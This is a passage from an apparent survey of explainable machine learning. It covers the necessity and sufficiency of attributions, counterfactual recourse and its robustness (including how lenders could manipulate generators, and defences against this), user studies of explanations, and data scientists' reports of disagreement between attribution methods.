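The experiments tested the top three features from LIME and SHAP on 200 inputs from each of three public datasets. They used DiCE and a reimplementation of Wachter and colleagues' method to generate counterfactuals. On German-Credit, which has 20 features, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50 per cent, and many were below 30 per cent. Changing the other 17 features produced nearly all the counterfactuals requested. The pattern was weaker on Adult-Income, which has eight features. LendingClub has a dominant feature, the lender's own loan grade, which LIME ranked first for 98 per cent of inputs. Changing LIME's top feature on this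 dataset was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but not enough to produce several.

Part of that last result comes from the formula. The loan grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can give at most six distinct counterfactuals, and its necessity can't exceed 75 per cent when the generator has to find eight. Seventeen features would also be expected to do more together than one can alone. But neither point explains why the top features on German-Credit so often failed to produce even one counterfactual.

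Sufficiency was close to zero on Adult-Income and German-Credit, and below 20 per cent for the loan grade when DiCE generated the counterfactuals. The other generator gave higher values on LendingClub because it often failed to find several distinct counterfactuals, so a poor search can make a feature look sufficient.

Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones. The clearest exception was in a hospital model that predicts admission from 222 features, where changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. In about a quarter of cases, the third-ranked feature was the severity level assigned by the triage nurse.

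Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, ran a similar test on four models that predict whether a drilling site holds oil or gas, but substituted values directly instead of searching for counterfactuals. For both LIME and SHAP, the second-ranked feature was more necessary than the first in two of the models, a naive Bayes classifier and an ensemble. These two failures are far from independent, because the naive Bayes classifier has five of the ensemble's seven votes. SHAP's ranking matched the order of sufficiency in all four models. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also reports that many common methods fail to identify necessary or sufficient features reliably.

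An experiment with a different attribution method gave more favourable results. In *GradCFA*, Sanderson, Mao and Woo (2025) searched for counterfactuals by gradient descent and scored each feature by the model's average gradient during the search. They then froze one feature at a time and searched again. The table gives the model's average confidence in the desired class at the end of the search.

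| Dataset | No feature frozen | Top feature frozen | Second feature frozen | Lowest-ranked feature frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Obesity level | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Fetal health | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.73 |

Freezing the top feature prevented the search from succeeding on all three datasets. These scores have an advantage over LIME's and SHAP's because the test repeats the kind of search that produced them. The datasets also have dominant features, such as weight in the obesity data, and SHAP picked the same top feature in each case. Average confidence also doesn't measure how often the search succeeded, since an average of 0.54 on a yes-or-no decision could include many failures.

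A feature can be crucial to the model even when the counterfactual that changes it is useless as advice. For someone who is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 100 kilograms, GradCFA's counterfactuals reduce weight to between 52 and 62 kilograms, but they also reduce height by 3 to 10 centimetres and lower how often the person exercises.

### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, define both properties over a chosen population of inputs. For a condition c and a decision y:

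probability of sufficiency = P(decision is y, given that c holds)

probability of necessity = P(c holds, given that the decision is y)

Suppose both loan scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and c is the condition "x1 is at least 0.5". Everyone who meets it gets the loan, so its probability of sufficiency for approval is 1. Its probability of necessity is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds, because a third of approved applicants qualify on x2 alone. This is a different kind of necessity from the one Mothilal and colleagues measure. B would keep the loan however far x1 alone was lowered, even though the condition covers two thirds of approvals.

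Watson and colleagues also show that, when a model's output is a yes-or-no decision, a feature's Shapley value is the average amount by which holding it fixed raises the probability of sufficiency of the features already held. This average can hide which combination of features is sufficient, so their method, LENS, lists the minimal combinations whose probability of sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold. It also reports the share of cases that the whole list covers.

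One example is the four-word film review "read book forget movie", which a model wrongly classified as positive. In the LENS analysis, "read", "forget" and "movie" are together sufficient for that prediction, and replacing any one of them with a neutral word reverses it. Similarly, A's two scores are together sufficient for A's denial, and changing either one can reverse it.

On credit data and spam emails, LENS found feature sets with a higher probability of sufficiency than SHAP's top features at every size from one to nine. LENS chooses sets by that measure, so the result shows only that SHAP's top features are not the most sufficient set of their size. Anchors missed its target of 0.9 in 14 of 100 credit cases, while LENS always met it. LENS also found smaller changes than DiCE for most of 50 people in the income data.

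LENS checks every subset of features. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, but the hospital model's 222 features have about 7 × 10⁶⁶. Watson and colleagues suggest first grouping the raw features into a few meaningful units, as they did when they treated an email's sender, subject line and opening sentence as units.

### Turning counterfactuals into scores

Counterfactuals can also provide attribution scores. Mothilal and colleagues score each feature by the share of counterfactuals that change it. With DiCE on German-Credit, the features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th were the top two for 98 per cent of inputs. The correlation between the counterfactual scores and those from LIME and SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative.

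DiCE deliberately varies its counterfactuals, however, and may change a feature that has little effect. The following example is based on one in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job and also has either a guarantor or both savings and a deposit. An approved applicant has all four, plus a telephone number that the lender ignores. If a counterfactual removes all five, counting changes gives each feature a score of one fifth. Shapley values computed on the decision, with the counterfactual as the baseline, give 7/12 to the job, 3/12 to the guarantor, 1/12 each to the savings and the deposit, and nothing to the telephone number.

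The two kinds of score agree when a counterfactual contains no unnecessary changes. If undoing any one of its c changes restores the original decision, the first feature to return to its old value accounts for the entire change in the decision. Each changed feature is equally likely to be first, so each gets a score of 1/c.

*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) keeps the model's numerical output but replaces SHAP's usual background data with counterfactuals for the person. SHAP then compares a rejected applicant with similar people who were accepted, instead of with an average customer. For A, with (0.50, 0.39) as the only counterfactual, x1 gets −0.10 and x2 gets zero, which correctly identifies x1 as the score to raise. If the background also includes (0.40, 0.50), both scores get −0.05. A might then split the effort between both scores and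 still not get the loan, as with ordinary Shapley values.

The score also doesn't show which way to move a feature. Like an ordinary SHAP value, it is −0.10 under both the rising model, where A has to raise x1, and the falling model, where A has to lower it. Albini and colleagues therefore add an arrow for each feature, pointing from its current value towards its average value in the counterfactuals. The arrow distinguishes the two models, but its direction comes from the counterfactuals, not the Shapley values. It can fail when counterfactuals lie on both sides of the person's current value, because their average may be close to that value.

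They tested the method on tree ensembles trained on three public datasets, drawing counterfactuals from the 100 nearest neighbours. It guided changes better than existing attribution methods on a measure they proposed in the same paper.

### How a small change can make recourse cheaper

All these tests depend on a program that finds counterfactuals, and some of these programs are easy to manipulate. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) study programs that improve a candidate step by step until no small step helps. The search can stop at a local optimum far from the person even if a closer counterfactual exists. Starting from a slightly different point may lead to the closer one.

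A dishonest lender could exploit this. In one of their examples, an auditor runs the generator on men and women and finds that they need similar changes to get a loan. Adding half a year to a man's age before the search greatly reduces the changes he needs. The lender can add this shift, δ, for the men it wants to favour, and the auditor's figures still look fair.

Slack and colleagues train the model and the shift δ together. The training rewards accurate predictions, a small δ, recourse that requires equally large changes from the two groups on unaltered inputs, and recourse that requires much smaller changes from the favoured group once δ is added. They use neural networks with four layers of 200 units on German credit data and on demographic and economic data about communities, which is used to predict violent crime. The table shows how many times smaller the required changes became for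 the favoured group. The size of δ is the sum of its changes to all features, in standard deviations.

| Generator | Communities: times cheaper | Communities: size of δ | Credit: times cheaper | Credit: size of δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 20.1 | 0.80 | 1.8 | 0.09 |
| The same, favouring fewer changes | 2.3 | 0.46 | 2.0 | 2.50 |
| Guided by typical examples | 2.6 | 0.46 | 2.2 | 2.21 |
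| DiCE | 4.5 | 1.73 | 2.0 | 0.09 |

The manipulation reduced accuracy only slightly, by at most 3.3 percentage points on the community data and 2.1 on the credit data. Two of the shifts on the credit data total more than two standard deviations, which is hard to call small. The other shifts on that dataset are tiny, and with them recourse still required only about half as much change.

Slack and colleagues measure the distance to a counterfactual from the person's original position, even when the search starts from the shifted one. The closer counterfactual found after the shift was therefore already available to that person, but the search from the original position missed it. If a generator always found the nearest counterfactual, no shift could produce a closer one, and the distance to the nearest counterfactual could differ between two people by no more than the distance between them.

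The conflict theorem of Fokkema and colleagues shows that even exact search can't make the advice itself stable on every model. A and A′ need changes of the same size, but to different scores. An auditor who compares only the sizes of the changes needs an exact search, but even with one, an applicant who compares advice with a neighbour may find a contradiction.

Slack and colleagues tried three defences for Wachter and colleagues' method on the community data:

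- **Starting the search elsewhere.** When the search began at a noisy copy of the input, the manipulation made recourse only 1.2 times cheaper. With a random starting point the figure was 4.3, and with the average of the positively classified inputs it was 16.9. The manipulated model trained against the noisy start was only 75.3 per cent accurate, compared with 81.2 for an unmodified model. An honest lender has no need to train its model this way, so it would probably not pay this price.
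- **Searching over fewer features.** They removed features from the search ten at a time, from 99 down to 59. The manipulation became less effective, with little effect on accuracy. But a person whose easiest option involves a removed feature won't hear of it.
- **Using a smaller model.** A network with a quarter of the parameters greatly reduced the manipulation, but accuracy fell from 80 to 72 per cent.

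Slack and colleagues deliberately built these models to fail, so their figures show what is possible, not what is typical. Leofante and Potyka's tests are better evidence of everyday instability because they used ordinary networks. Instability may also affect some groups more than others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, cites a 2021 evaluation by Artelt and Hammer in which minority groups received less robust counterfactuals. A small error in the record of someone from such a group could make the advice fail.

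### Three kinds of robustness

*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (2024) distinguishes three properties that researchers call robustness: similar inputs get similar counterfactuals, a counterfactual still works if the person carries it out imprecisely, and a counterfactual still works after the model changes.

The first property compares advice given to different people, so a counterfactual can have the other two without it. For example, A could be told to raise x1 to 0.55 and A′ to raise x2 to 0.55. Both would get the loan even if they fell a little short of 0.55, although the advice tells them to change different features.

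Retraining is also a practical problem. Slack and colleagues cite Pawelczyk and colleagues, who found that counterfactuals may not carry over between equally accurate models, and Rawal and colleagues, who found that recourse can become invalid when the data change. This can easily happen with the loan rule. Suppose the lender refits it as max(x1 − 0.03, x2). The table compares four pieces of advice for A under this refit, and when A falls 0.02 short of the recommended x1.

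| Advice to A | Total change | Scores changed | 0.02 short on x1 | Refitted rule | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise x1 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| Raise x1 to 0.53 | 0.13 | 1 | Approved | Approved | Denied |
| Raise x1 to 0.55 | 0.15 | 1 | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Raise both to 0.50 | 0.21 | 2 | Approved | Approved | Approved |

The nearest counterfactual requires the smallest change but is the least stable. Protecting A against both problems requires a change 1.5 times as large if A raises only x1, and more than twice as large if A raises both scores.

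### What the remedies cost

**A safety margin.** If the model's output changes by at most L for each unit of distance, a person who misses the target by ε loses at most L · ε. If retraining lowers the output by at most η anywhere, a counterfactual is safe from both when its present score is at least

T + η + L · ε

where T is the cut-off. For A this is 0.50 + 0.03 + 0.02, which gives the 0.55 in the table. The price in distance depends on how steeply the output rises beyond the cut-off. Where the output levels off, a small margin in score can require a long extra journey.

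Sanderson and colleagues' comparison on the credit approval data gives a rough idea of how much larger the changes become when counterfactuals clear a trained network's cut-off by a wider margin. Their implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method produced counterfactuals with an average confidence of 0.56, barely past the cut-off. Those from GradCFA reached 0.78, but their average distance was 0.15 instead of 0.03, and they changed 18 per cent of the features instead of 10. GradCFA is also designed to produce varied and realistic counterfactuals, so the margin accounts for only part of the difference. Sanderson and colleagues did not retrain the network to see which counterfactuals stayed valid.

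A lender can run that check itself by retraining the model on 59 fresh samples of data. If all 59 models approve the changed input, the lender can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of such models would. This doesn't cover a deliberate change of lending policy. The lender can also train the model on counterfactuals so that later versions are more likely to approve them, but the 2024 paper on model change warns that this may affect the model's performance.

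**Ranges instead of single values.** Günther and colleagues' explanation cards and the conjunctive counterfactuals of Ignatiev and colleagues describe a region where the new decision holds. A range doesn't have to increase the minimum change. If A learns that any x1 from 0.50 to 0.56 brings approval, reaching the lower end still takes a change of 0.10. An applicant who aims for the middle must change x1 by a further 0.03, but can then miss by up to 0.03 in either direction and still be approved. The range protects against imprecision only if the applicant stays away from its edge, so the benefit depends partly on how people read it. Retraining the model can also move the range.

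A person who receives several different counterfactuals may still have one that works if another fails. Sanderson and colleagues' experiments show the drawbacks of variety because they compare otherwise identical searches with and without a term that rewards differences between counterfactuals. Both searches rewarded closeness to the input and reaching the desired decision.

| Dataset | Average distance, without → with diversity term | Share of features changed, without → with diversity term |
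|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.14 → 0.16 | 19% → 20% |
| Obesity level | 0.06 → 0.17 | 25% → 29% |
| Fetal health | 0.29 → 0.46 | 51% → 51% |

The main drawback of the diversity term was greater distance, which nearly tripled on the obesity data. Without the term, the counterfactuals there were almost identical to one another, so making them more varied meant moving them further away.

Variety doesn't guarantee stability, since DiCE also rewards variety and Slack and colleagues could still manipulate the closest of its four counterfactuals. *DiCE-Extended* (Bakir, Goktas and Akyuz, 2025) therefore adds a robustness term to DiCE. The term uses the Dice–Sørensen coefficient, which measures the overlap between two sets as twice the number of shared members divided by the sum of the sets' sizes. If the sets contain the features to change, the coefficient is 0 for the nearest counterfactuals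 of A and A′, and 1 for any two people who both have to raise only x1, even if one has to raise it by 0.05 and the other by 0.40. On four public datasets, including German Credit and Lending Club, the paper reports more valid and more stable counterfactuals than those from standard DiCE.

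## Studies of people using the explanations

A program can compute every measure discussed so far. Testing whether explanations that score well are also useful requires experiments with people, which are fairly rare. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, cite a 2021 review in which Keane and colleagues found that only 21 per cent of studies of counterfactual methods included a user evaluation and 7 per cent used one to compare methods.

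### Predicting the model from sufficient rules

Studies commonly show people some explanations and then ask them to predict what the model will do on new inputs. In an early experiment of this kind, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) tested the sufficient rules found by their method, Anchors. A rule counted as sufficient if it preserved the model's decision at least 95 per cent of the time. For a model that judges the sentiment of reviews, "not" and "bad" together form such a rule for a positive prediction.

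The participants were 26 students who were taking or had taken a machine-learning course. Each saw rules on some tasks and LIME explanations on others, then predicted the models' outputs on new cases. The researchers asked them to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Each cell below gives the share of cases they answered, followed by the share of those answers that were correct.

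| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One sufficient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 80% / 55% | 89% / 68% | 43% / 100% |
| Reoffending | 64% / 83% | 55% / 98% | 25% / 98% |
| Questions about image 1 | 40% / 62% | 72% / 58% | 32% / 93% |
| Questions about image 2 | 31% / 68% | 54% / 76% | 27% / 99% |

Students with a rule were nearly always right when they answered, and they took between a third and two thirds as long as students with LIME. But they answered far fewer questions. For income, multiplying accuracy by the share of questions answered shows that students with a rule were right in about 43 per cent of cases and wrong in none, while students with LIME were right in 61 per cent and wrong in 28 per cent. Students with LIME gave more correct answers on all four tasks. On three of them they also gave many more wrong ones, but on reoffending they were as accurate as students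 with rules and answered more than twice as many questions. The advantage of a sufficient rule is that readers can tell when it applies, which matters most where a wrong prediction is worse than none.

In 2025, Bassan and colleagues cited this experiment as evidence that seeing several sufficient subsets helps people predict decisions more accurately than additive attributions do. After two explanations, participants were more accurate with rules than with LIME for reoffending (96 per cent versus 73 per cent), but less accurate for income (87 per cent versus 90 per cent).

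Rules also become long near the decision boundary. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the model puts a man in the higher income group with a probability of only 57 per cent. His rule lists nine of his 12 features, so it covers hardly anyone else. The researchers think LIME might be preferable in such cases. Applicants who narrowly miss a loan are also near the boundary, and they are the people most likely to want advice on what to change.

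Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, tested whether showing people several sufficient subsets helps them answer "what if" questions about images. They divided each image into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that preserve at least 90 per cent of the model's confidence when the rest is blank. Their "structured attention graph" displays up to three such sets that overlap as little as possible, along with how much confidence the model loses as patches are removed from each set.

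Sixty students each saw ten images, along with two versions of each that had different parts covered. They had to choose the version that the model would more confidently give the original label. Students with the graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for two groups given different kinds of saliency map. Guessing would give an average of 5. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later account of the work, reports that the graph raised accuracy from 57 per cent before students saw any explanation to 86 per cent afterwards, while the saliency maps made no significant difference.

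Another group saw only the sufficient sets, without the rest of the graph, and scored significantly lower than students who saw the full graph. Much of the benefit therefore came from seeing what happens when a patch is removed, which is very close to what the questions tested. A complete list of minimal sufficient subsets in theory determines which changes can alter a decision, but readers given three of them seem to need to be shown the effects of removal as well.

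### One property at a time

LIME explanations and sufficient rules differ in form, length and content, so comparing them can't show which property helped. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) varied the properties directly by constructing attributions that were stable, sparse (with few non-zero scores), both or neither, and otherwise as faithful as possible. The attributions with neither constraint were the most faithful. The stable ones were the same for every case.

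The participants treated fictional alien patients, so they couldn't rely on medical knowledge. To keep attitudes to AI from affecting the results, the researchers presented the attributions as advice from an "alien researcher". There were three tasks:

- **Forbidden feature:** decide whether a doctor used a forbidden trait in making a diagnosis.
- **What if:** decide whether a patient's risk score rose or fell after one measurement changed.
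- **Prediction:** predict whether the model would classify a patient as healthy or sick. Some participants did this under time pressure.

Before recruiting anyone, Nofshin and colleagues simulated the study with small decision trees in place of people. From the results they made 17 predictions about which of two types of attribution would work better on a particular task. They then recruited 287 people online and kept the 156 who passed comprehension checks. Each participant did one task with one type of attribution, with a median of ten people per condition. Everyone had ten practice cases with answers, then 30 test cases.

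| Task | Predicted best | Result among all participants | Result among the better half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat all three other types | The same |
| What if | Stable | Stable beat only sparse | Stable beat all three other types |
| Prediction | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse and stable combined | Faithful also beat stable |
| Prediction under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse beat faithful |

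The study confirmed 7 of the 17 predictions among all participants and 13 among the better-performing half. Participants never did significantly better with the type of attribution that the simulation had ranked lower.

Nofshin and colleagues looked at the better half of each condition because scores seemed to form two clusters. On one version of the prediction task, some people got nearly all 30 cases right and others got about 15, as expected from guessing. The researchers interpret the clusters as people who had worked out how to use the attribution and people who hadn't. They selected the better half using the same test scores they then compared. This reduces the spread within each group, so a statistical test that treats the selected people as a fresh sample will find significant differences too often. With normally distributed scores, a one-sided comparison of means would produce false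 positives about one time in nine instead of the intended one in 20. The researchers used a different test on much smaller groups, so the exact figure would differ, but the count of 13 is weaker evidence than it looks.

The better-performing half also included only about 78 of the 287 people recruited, a small part of the people a lender would have to serve. Splitting participants by something measured before they saw any attributions, such as an arithmetic test, would have avoided the statistical problem.

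The result for the forbidden feature is the most reliable, because it holds for all participants and the attributions were assigned at random. Participants learned to check whether the forbidden feature had a score of exactly zero. This check works only if a zero means that the model doesn't use the feature. The researchers knew which features their model used because they had written its functions themselves, but an auditor who applies SHAP to a trained network can get a zero for a feature that the network uses.

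The "what if" result is harder to interpret because many people with stable attributions succeeded by ignoring them and working out the pattern from the practice cases. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that attributions that never change are easier to ignore, which leaves more attention for the measurements. Since no group worked without attributions, it's unclear whether the stable ones helped people or the others hindered them.

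The result is consistent with the theorem that stable attributions can't always provide recourse, because participants only had to say whether a score would rise or fall after a given change, not find a change that would reverse a decision. The score also followed a clear overall trend with small local fluctuations. A stable attribution described the trend, while a faithful one followed the fluctuations, so the stable one was the better guide to larger changes. Smoothing had a similar advantage for the step-shaped function of Yeh and colleagues.

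The researchers chose functions for which the properties conflict. They also included test cases that the simulated users had answered correctly only when given the attribution predicted to be best. These choices make the study good at detecting whether a property can help with a task, but its effect sizes are weak evidence about ordinary models and questions.

### Single counterfactuals and intervals

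A counterfactual that gives a range tolerates imprecision better than one that gives a single value, but people may not find it more useful. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a model. Each person got no explanation, SHAP importance scores, a single-value counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. Both kinds of counterfactual described changes that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. The intervals covered a tenth of each feature's range.

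In the first 20 trials, participants saw a house's features, the model's prediction and, if their group received one, an explanation. They then estimated the true price. The table compares each group's errors with those of the group without explanations, on a standardised scale and adjusted for gender, education and age.

| Explanation | Difference in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | −0.097 | 0.163 |
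| Single counterfactual | −0.123 | 0.079 |
| Interval counterfactual | −0.164 | below 0.05 |

Only interval explanations beat having no explanation. Röber and colleagues write that their results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations" over the other types, but they also report no statistically significant differences between explanation types. Intervals reduced the error by only 0.041 more than single counterfactuals did, and the p-values in the table imply a standard error of about 0.07, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With the same standard error, the p-value for intervals against no explanation is about 0.02, slightly above the 0.017 threshold under a standard correction for three comparisons.

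Participants could see the model's prediction, so they might have improved their price estimates simply by moving them closer to it, without understanding the model any better. The next 20 trials tested understanding more directly by asking participants to guess both the true price and the model's prediction without help. The groups did not differ significantly on these trials.

In the final 30 trials, participants chose whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations when participants could see all ten features of the house, but not when three were hidden. Röber and colleagues treat choosing the model as a sign of trust, and participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But every group used the same model, so the study can't show whether intervals would also lead people to trust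 a bad one.

Participants did not have to carry out a recommended change either, so the intervals' tolerance of imprecision could not affect the results. Testing that tolerance would require participants to act on the advice and sometimes fall short of the recommended change.

### Whether metrics match human ratings

Researchers usually compare counterfactual methods by measures such as distance and the number of features changed, assuming that people prefer small changes to few features. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared seven such metrics with the ratings of 167 people. The 85 counterfactuals came from models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a person has heart disease. Participants rated them for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, sufficiency of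 detail and satisfaction. These five ratings agreed closely enough that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

Across all 85 counterfactuals, the only metric that correlated significantly with this score was the trust score, which compares a counterfactual's distance from examples of its new class with that from examples of the nearest other class. The correlation was 0.307, so the metric accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation in ratings. For the other six metrics, including distance and the number of features changed, the correlation was below 0.1 in size.

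Ratings followed opposite patterns for mushrooms and obesity, which the overall figures don't show. For mushrooms, ratings correlated negatively with distance and the number of features changed. For obesity, most correlations were positive, including those with the variety of features changed and with how many of the model's most important features were changed. For heart disease, no correlations were significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity.

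These preferences may be the reverse of what the paper reports. Participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. If the correlations use the original numbers, people preferred larger changes for mushrooms and gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores. The averages suggest that the numbers were not reversed. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which makes it the best-rated quality on the original scale but would make it the worst-rated on a reversed one. Either way, most metrics barely correlate with the ratings.

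Combining metrics didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five kinds of predictive model, and on average each kind did worse than predicting the mean rating. The best combination they highlight explained 33 per cent of the variation in satisfaction for heart disease, but picking the best of so many attempts exaggerates its value. Using more than three or four metrics made predictions worse.

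Liedeker and colleagues' study used only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per dataset, so it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more and can't rule out moderate ones. Raters also disagreed considerably, which limits how well any metric could match their average rating. Liedeker and colleagues argue that a metric would need a strong correlation to stand in for human judgement, and their sample was large enough to detect one. But ratings measure what people think of an explanation, and people may like one that doesn't help them predict the model or get a loan.

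### Which recourse people choose

Part of the mismatch between metrics and preferences may come from using the same distance function for everyone. Choudhury and colleagues first asked 20 people to imagine 20 loan rejections and choose between two ways of getting approved. One option was closer by plain distance. The other was closer by a weighted distance, in which a higher weight marks a feature as harder to change:

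weighted distance = Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢ′| / rangeᵢ

Here xᵢ is the present value of feature i, xᵢ′ the recommended value and wᵢ the weight. The researchers set the weights themselves, and people chose the option favoured by these weights only 36 per cent of the time. They chose the option that was closer by unweighted distance 64 per cent of the time, not much better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Their comments showed that they disagreed with the weights and with each other. One participant, for instance, would rather move from a private-sector job to a government one than ask for a smaller loan.

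In the main study, 41 people made 25 such choices in a first interview, and the researchers used these to estimate each person's weights. In a second interview, participants chose between the option closest by plain distance and one that was closer by their own weights. They picked the personalised option 80 per cent of the time on average, and only two people picked it less than half the time.

Choudhury and colleagues also found that when interviewers gradually increased a recommended change, participants eventually rejected it, often because it seemed unachievable. One thought that a credit score above 780 would take years of on-time payments. The limits on what participants would accept resemble the maximum reach in the conflict theorem of Fokkema and colleagues, except that they differ between people and between features. Rounding the recommended values did not change participants' choices.

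In the loan rule, applicant A can get the loan by raising x1 by 0.10 or x2 by 0.11. If A finds each point of x1 more than 10 per cent harder to change than a point of x2, then x2 is the better advice. The same applies to A′, the applicant with A's scores reversed, if A′ has the same weights. Both would then get the same advice, but the jump in advice would move to applicants with a higher x1 relative to x2. Two similar applicants with different weights could also get different advice for a good reason.

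Choudhury and colleagues combine the two findings in a model that first rejects any option beyond a person's limits and then picks the closest remaining option according to that person's weights. It correctly predicted 27 of the 32 choices in which both options were acceptable. Even if these choices were independent, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 68 to 93 per cent. The researchers warn that the 27 correct predictions may partly reflect overfitting, because they developed the model from the same study.

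People may also prefer being told why a system acted to being told what to change. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) showed 17 people six confusing situations in automated homes and offices. For each situation, participants ranked a causal explanation ("The air conditioning is on because it is sunny and all windows are closed"), a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. The causal explanations list conditions that triggered the system's action, so they resemble sufficient subsets.

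Participants favored neither causal nor counterfactual explanations overall. They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure, and counterfactuals when they wanted to change the situation and could act on the advice. On a five-point scale, they rated the wording of causal explanations 4.24 and that of counterfactuals 2.94, but they rated the content of the two types about equally. These patterns are tentative because the study had only 17 participants, recruited through personal contacts.

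Amgoud and Cooper rely on a preference for short explanations that not everyone shares. In Trapp and colleagues' study, participants who preferred short explanations tended to choose counterfactuals, while those who preferred longer ones chose causal explanations. A lender may therefore have to ask applicants what they want to know before choosing which kind of explanation to give.

### Experts and real stakes

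Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers, and none faced the decision being explained. Nofshin and colleagues offered a $1 bonus for the best performance in each condition. Röber and colleagues offered a chance to win a £50 gift card, with better odds for more accurate participants. Choudhury and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a lender had rejected them, and gave each a $30 gift card. Someone who needs a loan may read an explanation more carefully, and may find that a change that seemed acceptable in an interview is much harder to make.

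Experts may also want different things from an explanation than newcomers do. Nofshin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues in which experts liked LIME's explanations least because they varied least from case to case. Someone who reviews many decisions may learn little from an explanation that hardly changes, even if its stability helps a newcomer see the general pattern.

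## Practitioner surveys and legal duties to explain decisions

Data scientists decide which explanations most other people see. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always run more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Even if the 25 were a random sample, the true share who often see disagreement could be from about 64 to 95 per cent.

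### Measuring disagreement

Most of the 25 interviewees said two explanations disagreed if they had different top features (21 people), gave a feature opposite signs (19) or put the top features in a different order (18). Sixteen also compared particular pairs of features, such as salary and credit score. But 24 thought the numbers weren't comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides up a probability.

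Krishna and colleagues used these answers to define six metrics, most of which use only the k features with the largest scores. The last column gives each metric's average value for two random rankings of seven features with random signs, when k is 5.

| Metric | What it computes | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations include | 0.71 |
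| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position in both | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and the same sign | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0.50 |

They compared LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. For a neural network trained on criminal defendants' records with seven features, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be the highest, as they would be with random rankings. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 features.

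On news sentences, rank agreement among the top 11 words was poor, mostly below 0.1, though random rankings of a sentence of average length would reach only about 0.02. On photographs, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and SHAP, which scored large patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

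Some of this disagreement arises because only some methods multiply by the feature's value. On the tabular data, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, which both do this, agreed with each other but not with the gradient or SmoothGrad, which agreed with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that the most commonly reported disagreements compare methods that compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". It adds that a disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same baseline, path, perturbations and rule for evaluating a partly masked input.

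Two explanations can give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct. Under the rising model described earlier, SHAP gives applicant A's x1 of 0.40 an attribution of −0.10 because it is below the average applicant's score, while Integrated Gradients gives it 0.40 because it is above a baseline of zero. But one interviewee, who had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial and another in which it counted against, concluded that only the first made the prediction trustworthy.

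The metrics can also miss a difference that affects the outcome. Under the original loan rule, the gradient and the Shapley values both rank A's x1 first and x2 second, so their rank agreement is perfect. But with a reach of 0.12, A gets the loan by moving in the gradient's direction and not by moving in the direction of the Shapley values. The directions differ because the two methods give different ratios between the attributions to x1 and x2, which a ranking leaves out.

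### How data scientists choose

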